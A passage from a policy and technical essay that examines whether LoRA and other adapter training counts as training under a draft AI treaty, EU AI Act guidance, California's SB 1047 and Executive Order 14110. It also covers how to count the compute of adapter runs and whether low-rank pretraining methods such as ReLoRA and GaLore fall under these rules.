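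A defender of equivalence can reply that the argument settles the linear case and that the running-model reading covers the rest. It would be a mistake to broaden the argument to count any addition that has the same effect as some change to the weights, because prompts also have such effects and would then count too.

*Learning without training* (2025) shows this with some short algebra. In one block of a language model, the attention mechanism gathers information from the text and passes a list of numbers to a feed-forward matrix W. Let a be that list when the model sees only the user's question, and a′ the list when it also sees a prompt containing instructions or examples. With the prompt, the matrix produces Wa′. Without the prompt, it would produce the same result if W became

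W + W(a′ − a)aᵀ/‖a‖²

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. Multiplying this matrix by a gives Wa + W(a′ − a), which equals Wa′. The added term has rank 1, so within that block the prompt has the same effect as a very thin LoRA update. Blocks with skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer, need a small extra correction. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to multi-layer models of the Llama and Gemma types.

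Retrieval systems usually add documents to the prompt, so the same algebra applies to them. Under a purely functional definition, every question a user typed with a page of background would count as a training run. Rules separate training from inference in large part to leave people free to use existing systems, and a rule with this definition could not do that.

But the update to W that matches a prompt varies with the question, because the formula contains a and a′, which depend on the question. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that the update also differs between positions in the text. The derivation for Llama and Gemma models does not immediately yield one update that would replace the prompt for every question. A trained LoRA adapter, by contrast, is one fixed change that applies to every input.

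Training an adapter also differs physically from prompting. *Learning without training* makes clear that the chips never compute the weight update that would replace a prompt. The update is a mathematical description of a calculation they perform another way. During adapter training, the chips compute new values for A and B and write them to memory at each step. A definition can therefore require that someone has optimised the numbers and that the network can reuse them on other inputs. This would include LoRA and bottleneck adapters but exclude ordinary prompts and retrieved documents.

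Steering vectors are harder to classify. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that the software adds to a model's internal signals to change its behaviour. Adding one has the same effect as changing a bias, which is an ordinary parameter of a network. But people often compute steering vectors by averaging the model's signals over some examples, without using gradients, so a drafter would have to decide whether averaging counts as a learning method. One reason to include steering vectors is that, as Afdideh and colleagues note, activation steering can substantially alter behaviour with negligible compute.

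Any rule that covers changes to weights but not prompts also gives people a reason to use prompts. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes this possibility under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, where a company that substantially modifies a system can take on its provider's duties. The company might guide the model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that the modification was not substantial even though the effect was the same. A rule on training probably has to allow some of this, because otherwise it would have to regulate everyone's prompts.

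### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues' draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" through gradient-based or other search or learning methods, and names fine-tuning as an example. Its definitions of an AI and of parameters make it easier to include adapters. It defines an AI as a computational system that performs certain kinds of task, which fits a base model running with its adapter better than it fits a file. It describes parameters as "specifications of the propagation of information through a neural network", such as weights and biases. LoRA's A and B matrices fit this description, as do the matrices of a bottleneck adapter.

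The draft also defines "methods used to create frontier models", a term that covers such things as architectures, data curation and training algorithms. The definition excludes methods that "do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting". Someone could use this exclusion to argue for leaving LoRA out, but it applies only to that term and does not limit what counts as a training run. The same definition expressly includes post-training, which the draft defines as a training run after pretraining.

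The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to consider a treaty's context and purpose as well as its words. Scher and colleagues want to prevent large modifications to models that are already public, and exempting all adapters, whatever their size, would defeat that aim. On balance, their wording covers adapter training, whether or not anyone merges the adapter into the model's weights. *Article II*, part of a companion treaty text to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same definition and exclusion, so the same reading applies.

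### The European guidelines

In an annex on estimating compute, the European Commission's guidelines define training compute for a general-purpose model without systemic risk as the total "compute directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". This defines an amount of compute, not training itself, and the guidelines do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission also uses training compute to judge when a downstream modifier becomes a provider, so the definition matters to anyone who trains an adapter on another company's model.

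It is unclear whether the words "in the model" cover an adapter's weights. The Commission says it understands "model" broadly, because techniques such as quantisation and merging make it difficult to say where one model ends and the next begins. This is weaker support than it appears for counting an adapter as part of the model, because the statement concerns a provider's own development work, and the Commission treats changes by other people separately.

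A better argument comes from a recital to the Act, which the Commission quotes, about people modifying or fine-tuning models "into new models". If adapter training produces a new model, the relevant parameters are the new model's, which include A and B. The Commission treats fine-tuning as one way to modify a model, and Hacker and Holweg classify both adapter tuning and LoRA as fine-tuning. But Afdideh and colleagues observe that the Act has no technical definition of fine-tuning that would settle the matter.

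Whether training an adapter changes the model's weights matters less for models with systemic risk, because the Commission's general rule for them is to count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including some computation that updates no parameters.

### California's vetoed bill

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) provides the best textual support for the stored-file reading. The bill failed after the governor vetoed it, according to the bill record in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). It defined fine-tuning as using more data for "adjusting the model weights of a trained covered model" or of a derivative of such a model. Covered models were very large, so the example model would have been too small, but the wording would raise the same question for a larger model.

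A and B meet the bill's definition of a model weight, which is a numerical parameter in an AI model that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. They must also be weights *of a trained covered model*, which is harder to establish because they were not among that model's weights when the developer finished training it.

The word "derivative" offers a way around this. Under the bill, one kind of derivative was a copy of a covered model combined with other software. Arguably, a base model with an untrained adapter attached is such a copy, so A and B already belong to a derivative when training begins. An earlier version of the bill, which a California State Assembly committee summarised in June 2024, referred only to "a trained model", which gives this argument less support.

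The stored-file reading could have increased the duties of the original model's developer, who had to consider the risks from derivatives before releasing the model. The bill listed fine-tuned copies as derivatives only if the fine-tuning cost more than ten million dollars, so a cheaper adapter run that counted as fine-tuning would not have met that part of the definition. If the same run did not count as fine-tuning, it would have been some other post-training modification, and the bill treated copies with those modifications as derivatives regardless of cost.

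The California Legislature also used a much broader term, "post-training modification," for changing a model's capabilities by any means, including giving the model tools or data, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software. Developers had to explain how their safety testing addressed such modifications. That duty clearly covered adapters, no matter how a court might have read the definition of fine-tuning.

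### The revoked American order

US President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a model weight as a "numerical parameter within an AI model" that helps turn inputs into outputs. Executive Order 14148 revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

The order's definition easily covers adapters. The order defined an AI model as a component of an information system that uses computational techniques to produce outputs from inputs, and A and B are part of such a component once an operator has loaded them. The *Glossary* from NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, adopts the order's definition and lists "weights of fine-tuned models" as one type of model weight.

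The definition may even be too broad. Unlike California's, it does not require the number to be set by training, so a literal reading could include LoRA's constant α, which the user chooses, and perhaps the temperature.

But the order's definitions don't include training. They can settle whether A and B are model weights, but not whether the run that produced them was training. Biden dealt with part of the problem by defining dual-use foundation models to include those that people could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks. Under that test, a base model's status depends on what an adapter could make it do, whether or not the adapter changes the weights.

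### The wordings compared

The table applies each wording to the same training data and base model. For the first three texts, it shows whether the run counts. For the executive order, it shows only whether the trained numbers are model weights.

| Wording | Separate LoRA | Merged LoRA | Bottleneck adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: "optimizes an AI's parameters" | Yes. A and B are parameters of the running system. | Yes, because of the training. The merge is not itself a training run. | Yes. The nonlinear function makes no difference. |
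| European Commission: "parameter updates in the model" | Probably, if "the model" includes added matrices. | Almost certainly. | Probably, on the same condition. |
| California Legislature: "adjusting the model weights of a trained covered model" or derivative | Disputed. The answer may depend on whether the base with an untrained adapter is a derivative. | Probably, if a court treats training and merging as one act. | Disputed, unless the run also retrains original parameters. |
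| Biden: "numerical parameter within an AI model" | Yes, once an operator loads the adapter. | Yes. | Yes, once an operator loads the adapter. |

Houlsby and colleagues trained new values for the model's normalisation parameters along with their bottleneck adapters, so their method would count as changing the model's weights under the California wording. That result depends on a detail of their design, and a developer could easily leave those parameters unchanged.

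### A drafting fix and its cost

A drafter who wants to include adapters could write:

> Training means any computation that uses a learning or search method, whether gradient-based or not, to set numerical parameters that a neural network uses to compute its outputs and that can apply to more than one input. This includes setting parameters added to an existing model, whether or not anyone later merges them into it. Supplying text, images or other ordinary input to a model is not training.

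The first sentence adopts the running-model reading and limits it to learned numbers inside the network. The second treats merged and separate adapters the same, and also covers bottleneck adapters. The third excludes prompting and retrieval from training. Soft prompts would still count as training, because they are optimised numbers rather than ordinary input.

Existing texts need less rewriting. The draft treaty would only need "including parameters added to a trained model" after "an AI's parameters", and the European phrase could become "updates to parameters in, or added to, the model". California's definition could have begun "adjusting or adding to the model weights". Naming LoRA in the text would be simpler still, but developers could switch to a variant with another name.

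The main drawback of the fix is its breadth. Making a hobbyist's image-style adapter or a company's customer-service adapter would legally count as training, as would tuning a soft prompt of a few thousand numbers. A threshold or exemptions therefore matter more under a broad definition, because without them the rule will impose duties on a great many people whose runs are harmless.

Inspectors could also no longer rely on a matching hash for the base file to show that an operator had done no training. They would need some way to detect updates to matrices hundreds of times smaller than the model. The fix also leaves some gaps. For example, if one network produces a new adapter for another in a single pass, training the first network counts, but producing each adapter may not, because no one has optimised the adapter.

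Hacker and Holweg would rely less on the definition. They propose combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", an assessment of whether a modification introduces or amplifies risks. This could cover a small adapter that removes safeguards, whether the adapter is separate, merged or nonlinear. But someone would have to assess each modification, and a developer could not tell from the size of a planned run alone whether the rule would apply.

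## Counting the compute of an adapter run

If adapter training counts as training, anyone applying a compute threshold needs to know how much compute the training used. For the example run, different counting conventions give totals that differ by a factor of more than 300. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 70 billion frozen weights, which the run uses for every token but never changes.

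### Operations per token

For each token, training software does three calculations with every weight matrix W:

1. It computes the output, Wx, in the forward pass.
2. It passes the error signal back through W to the layers below.
3. It works out how each weight in W should change, which gives the gradient G, and adds the result to the total for the batch.

Each of the three calculations takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so full training takes 6 FLOP per weight for each token. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 6N FLOP per token, or 6ND for D tokens. The European Commission gives this formula for dense language models in the annex to its guidelines, and researchers commonly use it for full fine-tuning, as in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*.

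LoRA skips the third calculation for W. It can't skip the second, because the error signal still has to reach the adapters in lower layers. A frozen weight therefore costs 4 FLOP per token. The adapter's own parameters go through all three calculations and cost 6 each. If the adapter has P parameters, the total per token is:

4N + 6P

With N at 70 billion and P at 207 million, the example run takes about 281 billion FLOP per token, slightly more than two-thirds of the 420 billion that full fine-tuning would take.

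Thinking Machines Lab derives the same ratio from a single square matrix. It counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation, so its totals must be doubled to give FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, also counts four operations for a frozen parameter instead of six. Its formula is (2 × active parameters + 4 × total parameters) × D, which gives 4N + 6P if "active" means trained. Elsewhere in the study, "active" means used in the forward pass. Every parameter of a dense model is active in that sense, so a reader who confuses the two meanings gets 6N again.

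The formula applies when every layer has an adapter. The backward pass can stop at the lowest adapter, so a run takes about 3N FLOP per token if only the top half of the layers have adapters, and little more than 2N if only the last layer does.

The formula also omits the arithmetic that attention uses to compare tokens, which grows with the length of the text. This omission is small for ordinary training. Erben and colleagues find that the simple formula differs from a detailed count by about 6% for Llama 3.1 405B. But LoRA doesn't reduce this arithmetic, because the comparisons use no weights that could be frozen. If each training example were 100,000 tokens long, the adapter run would take about 83% as much arithmetic as full fine-tuning.

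The Commission's footnote on when to ignore attention compute gives a misleading test. It compares the model's number of *parameters* with a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context, and practically every language model passes. The usual test, which Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) state, compares the model's *width* with a twelfth of the number of tokens. The example model has a width of 8,192, so its attention compute roughly equals the rest of its compute at around 100,000 tokens.

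### Three totals for one run

| Convention | FLOP per token | Total for 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters, as in full training | 6N | 4.2 × 10^18 |
| LoRA count | 4N + 6P | 2.8 × 10^18 |
| Trained parameters only | 6P | 1.2 × 10^16 |

The first total is about 340 times the third. The LoRA count is the right one for this run, which has adapters in every layer and training examples of ordinary length. Using 6N counts 70 billion weight gradients that the software never computes, while 6P leaves out more than 99% of the arithmetic.

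The Commission's phrase "directly contributing to parameter updates" covers the forward and backward passes through W, because the software can't compute the gradients for A and B without them. The phrase therefore doesn't justify using 6P, which counts only the operations on A and B. The annex also tells providers to multiply the number of passes by all the operations in a full pass, and makes no exception for frozen weights. Erben and colleagues list updates to a partly frozen model among the operations that a provider should include.

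All three conventions also depend on D, the number of tokens the software processes, which can be much larger than the number in the dataset. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model trained 164 times over on 61 billion tokens counts as trained on 10 trillion. Likewise, three passes through a fine-tuning dataset take three times the compute of one. Prompts count even when the software scores only the answers, because they go through the same matrices. General text that a developer mixes in to limit forgetting also counts. Riemer and colleagues calculate that adding one such example for every example in the dataset doubles the compute.

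### Why published counts disagree

Yang and colleagues estimate that LoRA takes about a third of the compute of full fine-tuning. They count the forward pass through the whole model but the backward pass only for the adapter, which gives 2N + 6P. This leaves out the step of passing gradients from the output back through any frozen layers to the layer being trained, which their main text says is necessary. The mistake understates the savings from their own method, which trains part of one layer with about 1% of the compute of full fine-tuning. They say it uses 30 times less compute than LoRA, but the difference would be more than 60 times if they counted the backward pass through the frozen layers.

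Riemer and colleagues estimate that LoRA takes about half the compute of full fine-tuning. They assume that the backward pass of full fine-tuning takes as much compute as the forward pass, although it contains two calculations of that size, and they call LoRA's backward pass "insignificant" when the adapter is small. Their estimate for LoRA is therefore 2N FLOP, the same as Yang and colleagues'. It is a larger share of full fine-tuning than Yang and colleagues found only because Riemer and colleagues also underestimate full fine-tuning. For the example run, both methods give about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, half the correct figure. They would be nearly right if the adapter were only in the last layer.

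He et al. write that LoRA adds FLOP in both training and inference. This is true compared with running the frozen model alone, since a separate adapter adds 2P to each forward pass, or about 0.3% in the example. Compared with full fine-tuning, however, LoRA adds 6P and saves 2N, so it needs more arithmetic only if the adapter has more than a third as many parameters as the base. The example adapter would reach that size at a rank of about 1,800.

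A per-token saving also disappears if the adapter needs more tokens to learn the same thing. The rank-8 adapter in the curriculum experiment took 56% more training steps, so it would have used about as much compute as full fine-tuning.

### Running time is a poor substitute

Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, accepts that LoRA needs about two-thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning but found that it often takes longer. Ko timed three models of 345 million to 1.5 billion parameters on one Nvidia A100 chip, with four texts per batch. LoRA's combined forward and backward time was 11 to 47% longer than that of full fine-tuning in all six comparisons. Ko attributes this to the chip processing the adapter's small multiplications one after another alongside the large ones, with a fixed delay for each. The delay matters less when the large matrices keep the chip busy for longer,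 so these results are weak evidence about a 70-billion-parameter model. The timings also exclude the final step of writing the new weights, which takes far more work in full fine-tuning.

Another of Ko's experiments helps settle the dispute about the backward pass. It used PaCA, which has no adapter and trains a small selection of the original weights. Nearly all the weights stay frozen, so PaCA should also take about 4N operations per token. Ko trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with PaCA in every layer, then only in the upper three-quarters, then only in the upper half. The backward pass could stop early in the last two runs, which should have reduced the arithmetic by 12.5% and 25%. Training time fell by 13% and 29%. If passing gradients through frozen weights took almost no compute, stopping early would have saved almost no time.

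LoRA took 20% longer than PaCA on that model, so the adapter's delays were still noticeable at 7 billion parameters. But He and colleagues point out that LoRA can shorten training across several machines because the chips have fewer gradients to exchange. An inspector would therefore need to know a good deal about the set-up before inferring from a run's duration how much arithmetic it involved.

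### The 30% margin

The Commission lets providers choose how they count compute, provided they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions and uncertainties.

For the example run, the estimate from the annex's formula falls just outside this margin. A company that uses 6ND reports 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP, so the true figure should be at least 2.94 × 10^18. The LoRA count is 2.81 × 10^18, so the company has overstated the run by 33% of the reported figure. The estimate would fall within the margin if the adapter's rank were above about 180, because of the adapter's own arithmetic, or if the training examples were longer than about 3,300 tokens, because of attention.

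A regulator is unlikely to object to overstated compute, since overstating can only bring a run closer to a threshold. But a company that knows its base model is frozen can hardly call 6ND its best judgement when a more accurate formula is just as easy to use. Reporting 6P would be a much more serious error, because it understates the run's compute by a factor of more than 200.

### Estimating from the hardware

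The annex also allows an estimate from chip use:

compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Suppose the example run takes 15 minutes on eight H100 chips. The Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second for this chip. At 40% utilisation, the formula gives 2.85 × 10^18 FLOP, very close to the LoRA count.

Utilisation is the difficult number to get right. It should be the share of the chip's peak arithmetic rate that the run achieved, which Erben and colleagues put at 20 to 60% for language models. Common monitoring tools also use "utilisation" for the share of time in which the chip was doing anything at all. An adapter run might score 95% on that measure, and using that figure would raise the estimate to 6.8 × 10^18.

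Training software can introduce a different error, because many programs calculate utilisation by counting tokens and assuming 6N operations for each. For this run, such a program would report 59% instead of 40%, and the hardware formula would return 4.2 × 10^18. This would match a 6ND estimate but not confirm it, because both figures assume 6N operations per token.

Erben and colleagues compared the two kinds of estimate for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both, and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product) and look more closely where the gap is large. Their annex gives the harmonic mean instead, but when the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the two means differ by less than 2%. Comparing the two estimates is a useful check on an adapter run, provided that the utilisation figure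 wasn't itself calculated from the formula.

### Precision and recomputation

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so storing the example model's weights in 4 bits leaves the count at 2.8 × 10^18. The hardware formula does depend on precision, because chips process lower-precision numbers faster, typically twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The formula should use the chip's peak speed for the format in which it multiplies, which is 16 bits with QLoRA.

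Erben and colleagues also favour equal counting, except for models with one-bit weights. They suggest that the 6 in 6ND could fall to 0.16 for these models, so an adapter run on one would add almost nothing to the count. They get that number by comparing the energy that the operations use. The Commission's count doesn't include energy, so the number isn't a sound basis for a European estimate.

Training normally stores the intermediate results of the forward pass for use in the backward pass. To save memory, the software can instead discard most of them and recalculate them when needed. This recomputation adds at most one more forward pass, or 2N operations per token. The Commission lets providers leave recomputation out of the count. With full recomputation, the chips in the example would perform about 4.2 × 10^18 operations, of which 2.8 × 10^18 would count. The physical total happens to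 equal 6ND, so a hardware log could again appear to support the wrong formula.

### Reinforcement learning and reference models

In reinforcement learning, the model first generates the answers it is then trained on. Generating them takes about 2N FLOP per token, and training on them takes another 4N + 6P.

Whether the compute used to generate samples counts depends on which of the Commission's two definitions applies. The Commission's detailed rules on generated data concern cumulative compute, the broader measure for models that have or may have systemic risk. The example model is below the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold, so the narrower measure, compute directly contributing to parameter updates, would normally apply. The Commission doesn't say whether this measure includes generating samples.

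Erben and colleagues count the compute of any process that creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state, since those inputs would lose much of their value in training another model. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on it took about 10^11 FLOP. Leaving out the self-play would have omitted more than 99% of the compute.

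For language models the proportions are usually less extreme. Thinking Machines Lab's 320,000 attempts at mathematics problems would total 320 million tokens if they averaged 1,000 tokens each. On the example model, generating them would take 4.5 × 10^19 FLOP and training on them 9.0 × 10^19. The total is nearly 50 times that of the supervised run, and a third of it is sampling. If the developer sampled ten attempts for each one used in training, sampling would take five times as much compute as training.

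Some methods also run the original model on the same text and penalise the new one for drifting away from it. This extra forward pass adds 2N and brings the total back to about 6N. Riemer and colleagues write that LoRA makes this possible with little extra computation, because both versions share the same base weights. Sharing weights saves memory, but the software still has to do the multiplications separately for each version, because after the first adapter the two versions feed different numbers into every later matrix.

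Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, needs a similar pass. Erben and colleagues would count this pass because its results are useless for any other model. In their example, the 405-billion-parameter model Tülu, the whole stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training.

### Data from other models

A developer can also buy training examples or generate them with a larger model. Generating the example run's 10 million tokens with a 405-billion-parameter model would take about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, nearly three times as much as training the adapter on them.

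Under the cumulative measure, the Commission counts the compute used to generate training data unless that data is publicly accessible. The count includes rejected examples, so a developer who generates 100 and keeps the best 10 must count all 100. It excludes the compute used to train the larger model that generates the data, or a separate model that scores answers. The Commission exempts publicly accessible data because it may be impossible to tell from other public text, so a developer could avoid counting the compute by publishing the dataset.

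Erben and colleagues would leave out all reusable generated data, partly so that a company that generates its own examples doesn't look worse than one that buys them. They acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals include synthetic data generation in cumulative compute, which makes their position hard to adopt in Europe. But the Commission's rule is hard to apply when a developer buys answers through another company's interface, because the developer usually doesn't know how large the model is and has no hardware logs to consult.

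### Failed runs and searches

LoRA is sensitive to the learning rate, so a developer may train 20 adapters with different settings and keep one. The kept run takes 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP and the whole search takes 5.6 × 10^19. Erben and colleagues would count only the final run. The Commission excludes exploratory research and other compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans".

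That exclusion fits a researcher who studies failed runs and designs a better one. It fits less well when software trains 20 adapters and automatically selects the best, which resembles generating 100 examples and selecting 10. The Commission counts the compute used to generate the rejected examples but doesn't say whether to count the compute used to train rejected adapters.

The compute used in rejected runs probably should not count. Those runs made no updates to the adapter that the developer kept, and choosing one run from 20 conveys at most about 4.3 bits of information, far less than the training data supplies. But if the developer averages several adapters, or starts a new run from the best of the last round, the result builds on weights from the earlier runs, and their compute should count. For the same reason, a crashed run's compute up to the last saved copy counts if training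 resumes from there, but the compute used after that copy does not.

### A record that another party can check

Erben and colleagues ask developers to keep a record of the chips, running time, utilisation, architecture and estimation method, and ideally a formula for each phase of training. For an adapter run, the record also needs to state what stayed frozen and what the developer left out. This sheet gives these entries for the example, assuming the eight-chip set-up above, examples of 1,000 tokens and 19 rejected trial runs.

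| Entry | Example run | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Dense, 70 billion parameters, all frozen | Count the numbers in the weight file and record its hash |
| Adapter | Rank 16, all linear layers, 207,093,760 parameters | Count the numbers in the adapter file |
| Lowest adapted layer | First of 80 | Read it from the adapter file |
| Tokens processed | 10 million, including prompts, padding and repeats | Convert the dataset to tokens and multiply by the number of passes |
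| Average length of example | 1,000 tokens | Measure the dataset |
| Samples and reference passes | None | Inspect the training settings and logs |
| Data from other models | None | Inspect the dataset's source records |
| Formula | (4N + 6P)D, with a multiplication and an addition as two operations | Recalculate |
| Result | 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP | Compare with the hardware estimate |
| Hardware | Eight H100s, 15 minutes, 16-bit arithmetic, 40% of peak | Compare with chip logs or the cloud provider's bill |
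| Hardware estimate | 2.85 × 10^18 FLOP | Recalculate, after confirming how the software measured utilisation |
| Recomputation | None | Inspect the training settings |
| Excluded runs | 19 trials, 5.3 × 10^19 FLOP | Compare with the list of jobs on the same chips |

The number of tokens is the hardest entry to verify. An adapter file has the same size whether its maker trained it on 10 million tokens or a billion, and a dishonest developer could show an inspector only part of the dataset. The hardware entry limits how far the developer could understate the total. Even at their theoretical peak, eight H100s could perform only 7.1 × 10^18 operations in 15 minutes, enough to train this adapter on about 25 million tokens.

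## Classifying pretraining done with low-rank updates

An adapter exemption meant to spare hobbyists and small companies could also cover pretraining, whether it names LoRA or excludes any training that leaves existing weights frozen. One small adapter can't hold what a model learns in pretraining, but a developer can train an adapter, merge it into the weights, train a new adapter on the result, and repeat. If the initial weights are random, this trains a model from scratch, even though each step looks like adapter training.

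Researchers have tried pretraining models with low-rank updates. They have also developed several methods that have "low-rank" in their names but use no adapter, and a rule has to distinguish these from the methods that do use one.

### ReLoRA: train, merge, restart

Lialin, Muckatira and colleagues (2023), in *ReLoRA*, introduced the first well-known method of this kind for language models. It works as follows:

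1. Train the whole model in the ordinary way for a while (the "warm start").
2. Freeze each large matrix W and attach an untrained LoRA pair.
3. Train the pair for a few thousand steps.
4. Merge the pair by replacing W with W + sBA, where s is a fixed scaling factor.
5. Reset the pair to its untrained state, then return to step 3.

The optimiser, the part of the training software that turns gradients into weight changes, complicates the restart. The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps running averages of past gradients, which would push the new pair in the directions that the old pair had already learned. Lialin and colleagues therefore erased 99% of the averages at each restart. They also dropped the learning rate to zero and raised it again over the next 50 to 100 steps. Training broke down when they left out this learning rate reset.

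### How the ranks add up

The rank of a sum of two matrices is at most the sum of their ranks. After k cycles, ReLoRA has changed each matrix by

ΔW = s(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + BₖAₖ)

which has a rank of at most k × r. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has a full rank of 4,096, so at rank 128 the total change needs at least 4,096 / 128 = 32 cycles to reach full rank. The widest matrices in the example model would need 512 cycles at rank 16.

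These are minimums, because the total rank grows more slowly when a new pair learns directions that an earlier pair already covered. He and colleagues note that ReLoRA guarantees no lower bound on the total rank. Lialin and colleagues' standard schedule had three low-rank phases at rank 128, so the adapters could add a rank of at most 384 to the 1,024-wide matrices of a 350-million-parameter model. The resulting changes still resembled those of full training more than those of a single LoRA adapter.

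### How well ReLoRA works

These experiments usually score a model by perplexity, which measures how uncertain it is about the next token, so lower is better. Lialin and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 23.1 billion tokens. It reached a perplexity of 17.27 with ReLoRA, compared with 16.83 with full training and 18.23 with a single LoRA pair that was never restarted. ReLoRA cut memory use from 27.8 to 22.3 gigabytes per chip and training time on eight A100 chips from 93.5 to 86 hours.

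However, the first third of that run was ordinary full training, and this warm start seems to account for much of ReLoRA's performance. On a 130-million-parameter model, ReLoRA reached a perplexity of 25.04 with a warm start and 29.77 without one, while full training reached 23.65. A warm start followed by a single LoRA pair reached 25.46, so the restarts improved perplexity by only 0.42.

Later studies left out the warm start. Weiss, Africa and colleagues (*Investigating ReLoRA*, 2025) trained models of 11 million and 66 million parameters on 41.9 billion tokens, restarting a rank-16 adapter every 2,000 steps. ReLoRA's loss was close to that of full training on the smaller model but further behind on the larger one. Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (*Beyond Perplexity*, 2026) trained a 350-million-parameter model and got a perplexity of 29.99 with ReLoRA, against 19.43 with full training.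 Both teams ran each configuration only once.

This test omits the warm start, so it isn't a fair test of the method Lialin and colleagues proposed. But it is more relevant to an adapter exemption, because the warm start is ordinary training under any definition. On this evidence, pretraining through adapters alone is possible but gives a clearly worse model.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a developer can download an open-weight model as the warm start. Its maker has already done the full training, and the developer could continue it for trillions of tokens with merged adapters. Lialin and colleagues list continued pretraining of existing models as future work. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that successive merged adapters make a model forget earlier skills, which gives some reason to doubt that this approach would work well. But they trained on six different tasks in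 turn, and a developer who used the same broad mixture of text throughout would probably see less forgetting.

### GaLore is an optimiser, not an adapter

GaLore, short for gradient low-rank projection, adds no adapter and freezes nothing. It is a way of saving memory while training every weight. Adam normally stores two running averages per weight, or 2mn numbers for an m × n matrix. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GaLore*, shrink that store in four steps:

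1. Compute the full gradient G for W, as in ordinary training.
2. Project it into a smaller space, R = PᵀG, where P has m rows and r columns.
3. Run Adam on R, which gives a small update N.
4. Project the update back to full size and apply it to every weight: W ← W + ηαPN.

Here G points in the direction that reduces the error, η is the learning rate and α is a scaling constant. Every few hundred steps, the software chooses a new P from the strongest directions in the current gradient, so the total change combines updates from many low-rank spaces. The optimiser stores 2nr + mr numbers instead of 2mn. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 1,024, that is 12.6 million instead of 33.6 million.

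GaLore comes much closer to full training than ReLoRA does without a warm start. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 19.7 billion tokens, Zhao and colleagues reached a perplexity of 14.65, against 14.61 with 8-bit Adam, which stores its averages in 8 bits. The estimated memory for weights and optimiser fell from 26 to 18 gigabytes. *GaLore 2* (Su, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports training a model of the same size from scratch on 500 billion tokens, using 256 H100 chips. GaLore was slightly behind 8-bit Adam for the first 150 billion tokens but matched it by the end, and the two models had similar scores on most groups of tests.

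A weight-update definition covers GaLore on any reading, since the optimiser writes to the original weights at every step. But the weight files alone may not show which method a developer used. Between two changes of P, GaLore's updates add up to a matrix of rank at most r, as do the updates in one ReLoRA cycle. Subtracting two weight files saved in that interval would therefore give the same kind of low-rank difference, unless the optimiser also shrank all the weights slightly at each step, as many do.

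The names of these methods don't help classify them either. *Taming Momentum* (2026) describes LoRA-Pre, an optimiser that stores Adam's averages in low-rank form, and uses it to pretrain Llama models of up to 1 billion parameters. A lawyer could try to fit it under an exemption for "LoRA methods". *MoARa* (2026), which refines GaLore, also applies its changes to five other low-rank pretraining methods, so a statute that listed methods by name would soon be out of date.

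### Parallel adapters on separate machines

ReLoRA trains its adapters one after another. *Training Neural Networks from Scratch with Parallel Low-Rank Adapters* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that trains many at once. Each machine, or worker, receives the same base weights, its own LoRA pair and its own share of the data. After about ten steps, the workers send in their adapters. The software averages the products BA and adds the result to the base weights, and the workers continue training from there.

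With 32 workers and rank-64 adapters, the update from one merge can have a rank of up to 32 × 64 = 2,048. That exceeds 1,536, the largest dimension in the small image-recognition model that Huh and colleagues used, so a single merge could be full-rank. On a set of 100 image categories, the model trained this way classified 73.7% of test images correctly, compared with 72.0% for standard training. When the workers merged only every 100 steps, accuracy fell to 61.0%. On the full 1,000 categories, the method needed 40% more training examples to match standard training.

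Huh and colleagues estimate that each device needs about a third of the usual memory, partly because it can hold the frozen base in 4 bits. The workers also exchange only adapters, which makes slower connections between them practical. To a regulator, a pretraining run could therefore look like dozens of separate jobs, each fine-tuning a quantised model with LoRA. The experiments mainly covered vision models, and it is still unclear whether the method would work for a large language model.

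### Models with no base at all

A developer can also drop W and train each large matrix as the product of two thin ones from the start. This used to work badly. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, a 1-billion-parameter model built this way had a perplexity of 142.53, against 15.56 for an ordinary one. One difficulty is that doubling one thin matrix and halving the other leaves their product unchanged, so an optimiser that adjusts them separately has poor control over the product's size.

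In *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining*, Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026) fixed much of this by limiting how far each training step can change the product. Their 454-million-parameter model, with ranks a quarter of the full width, matched an ordinary 780-million-parameter model trained with the same compute. Only the embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, remained ordinary matrices.

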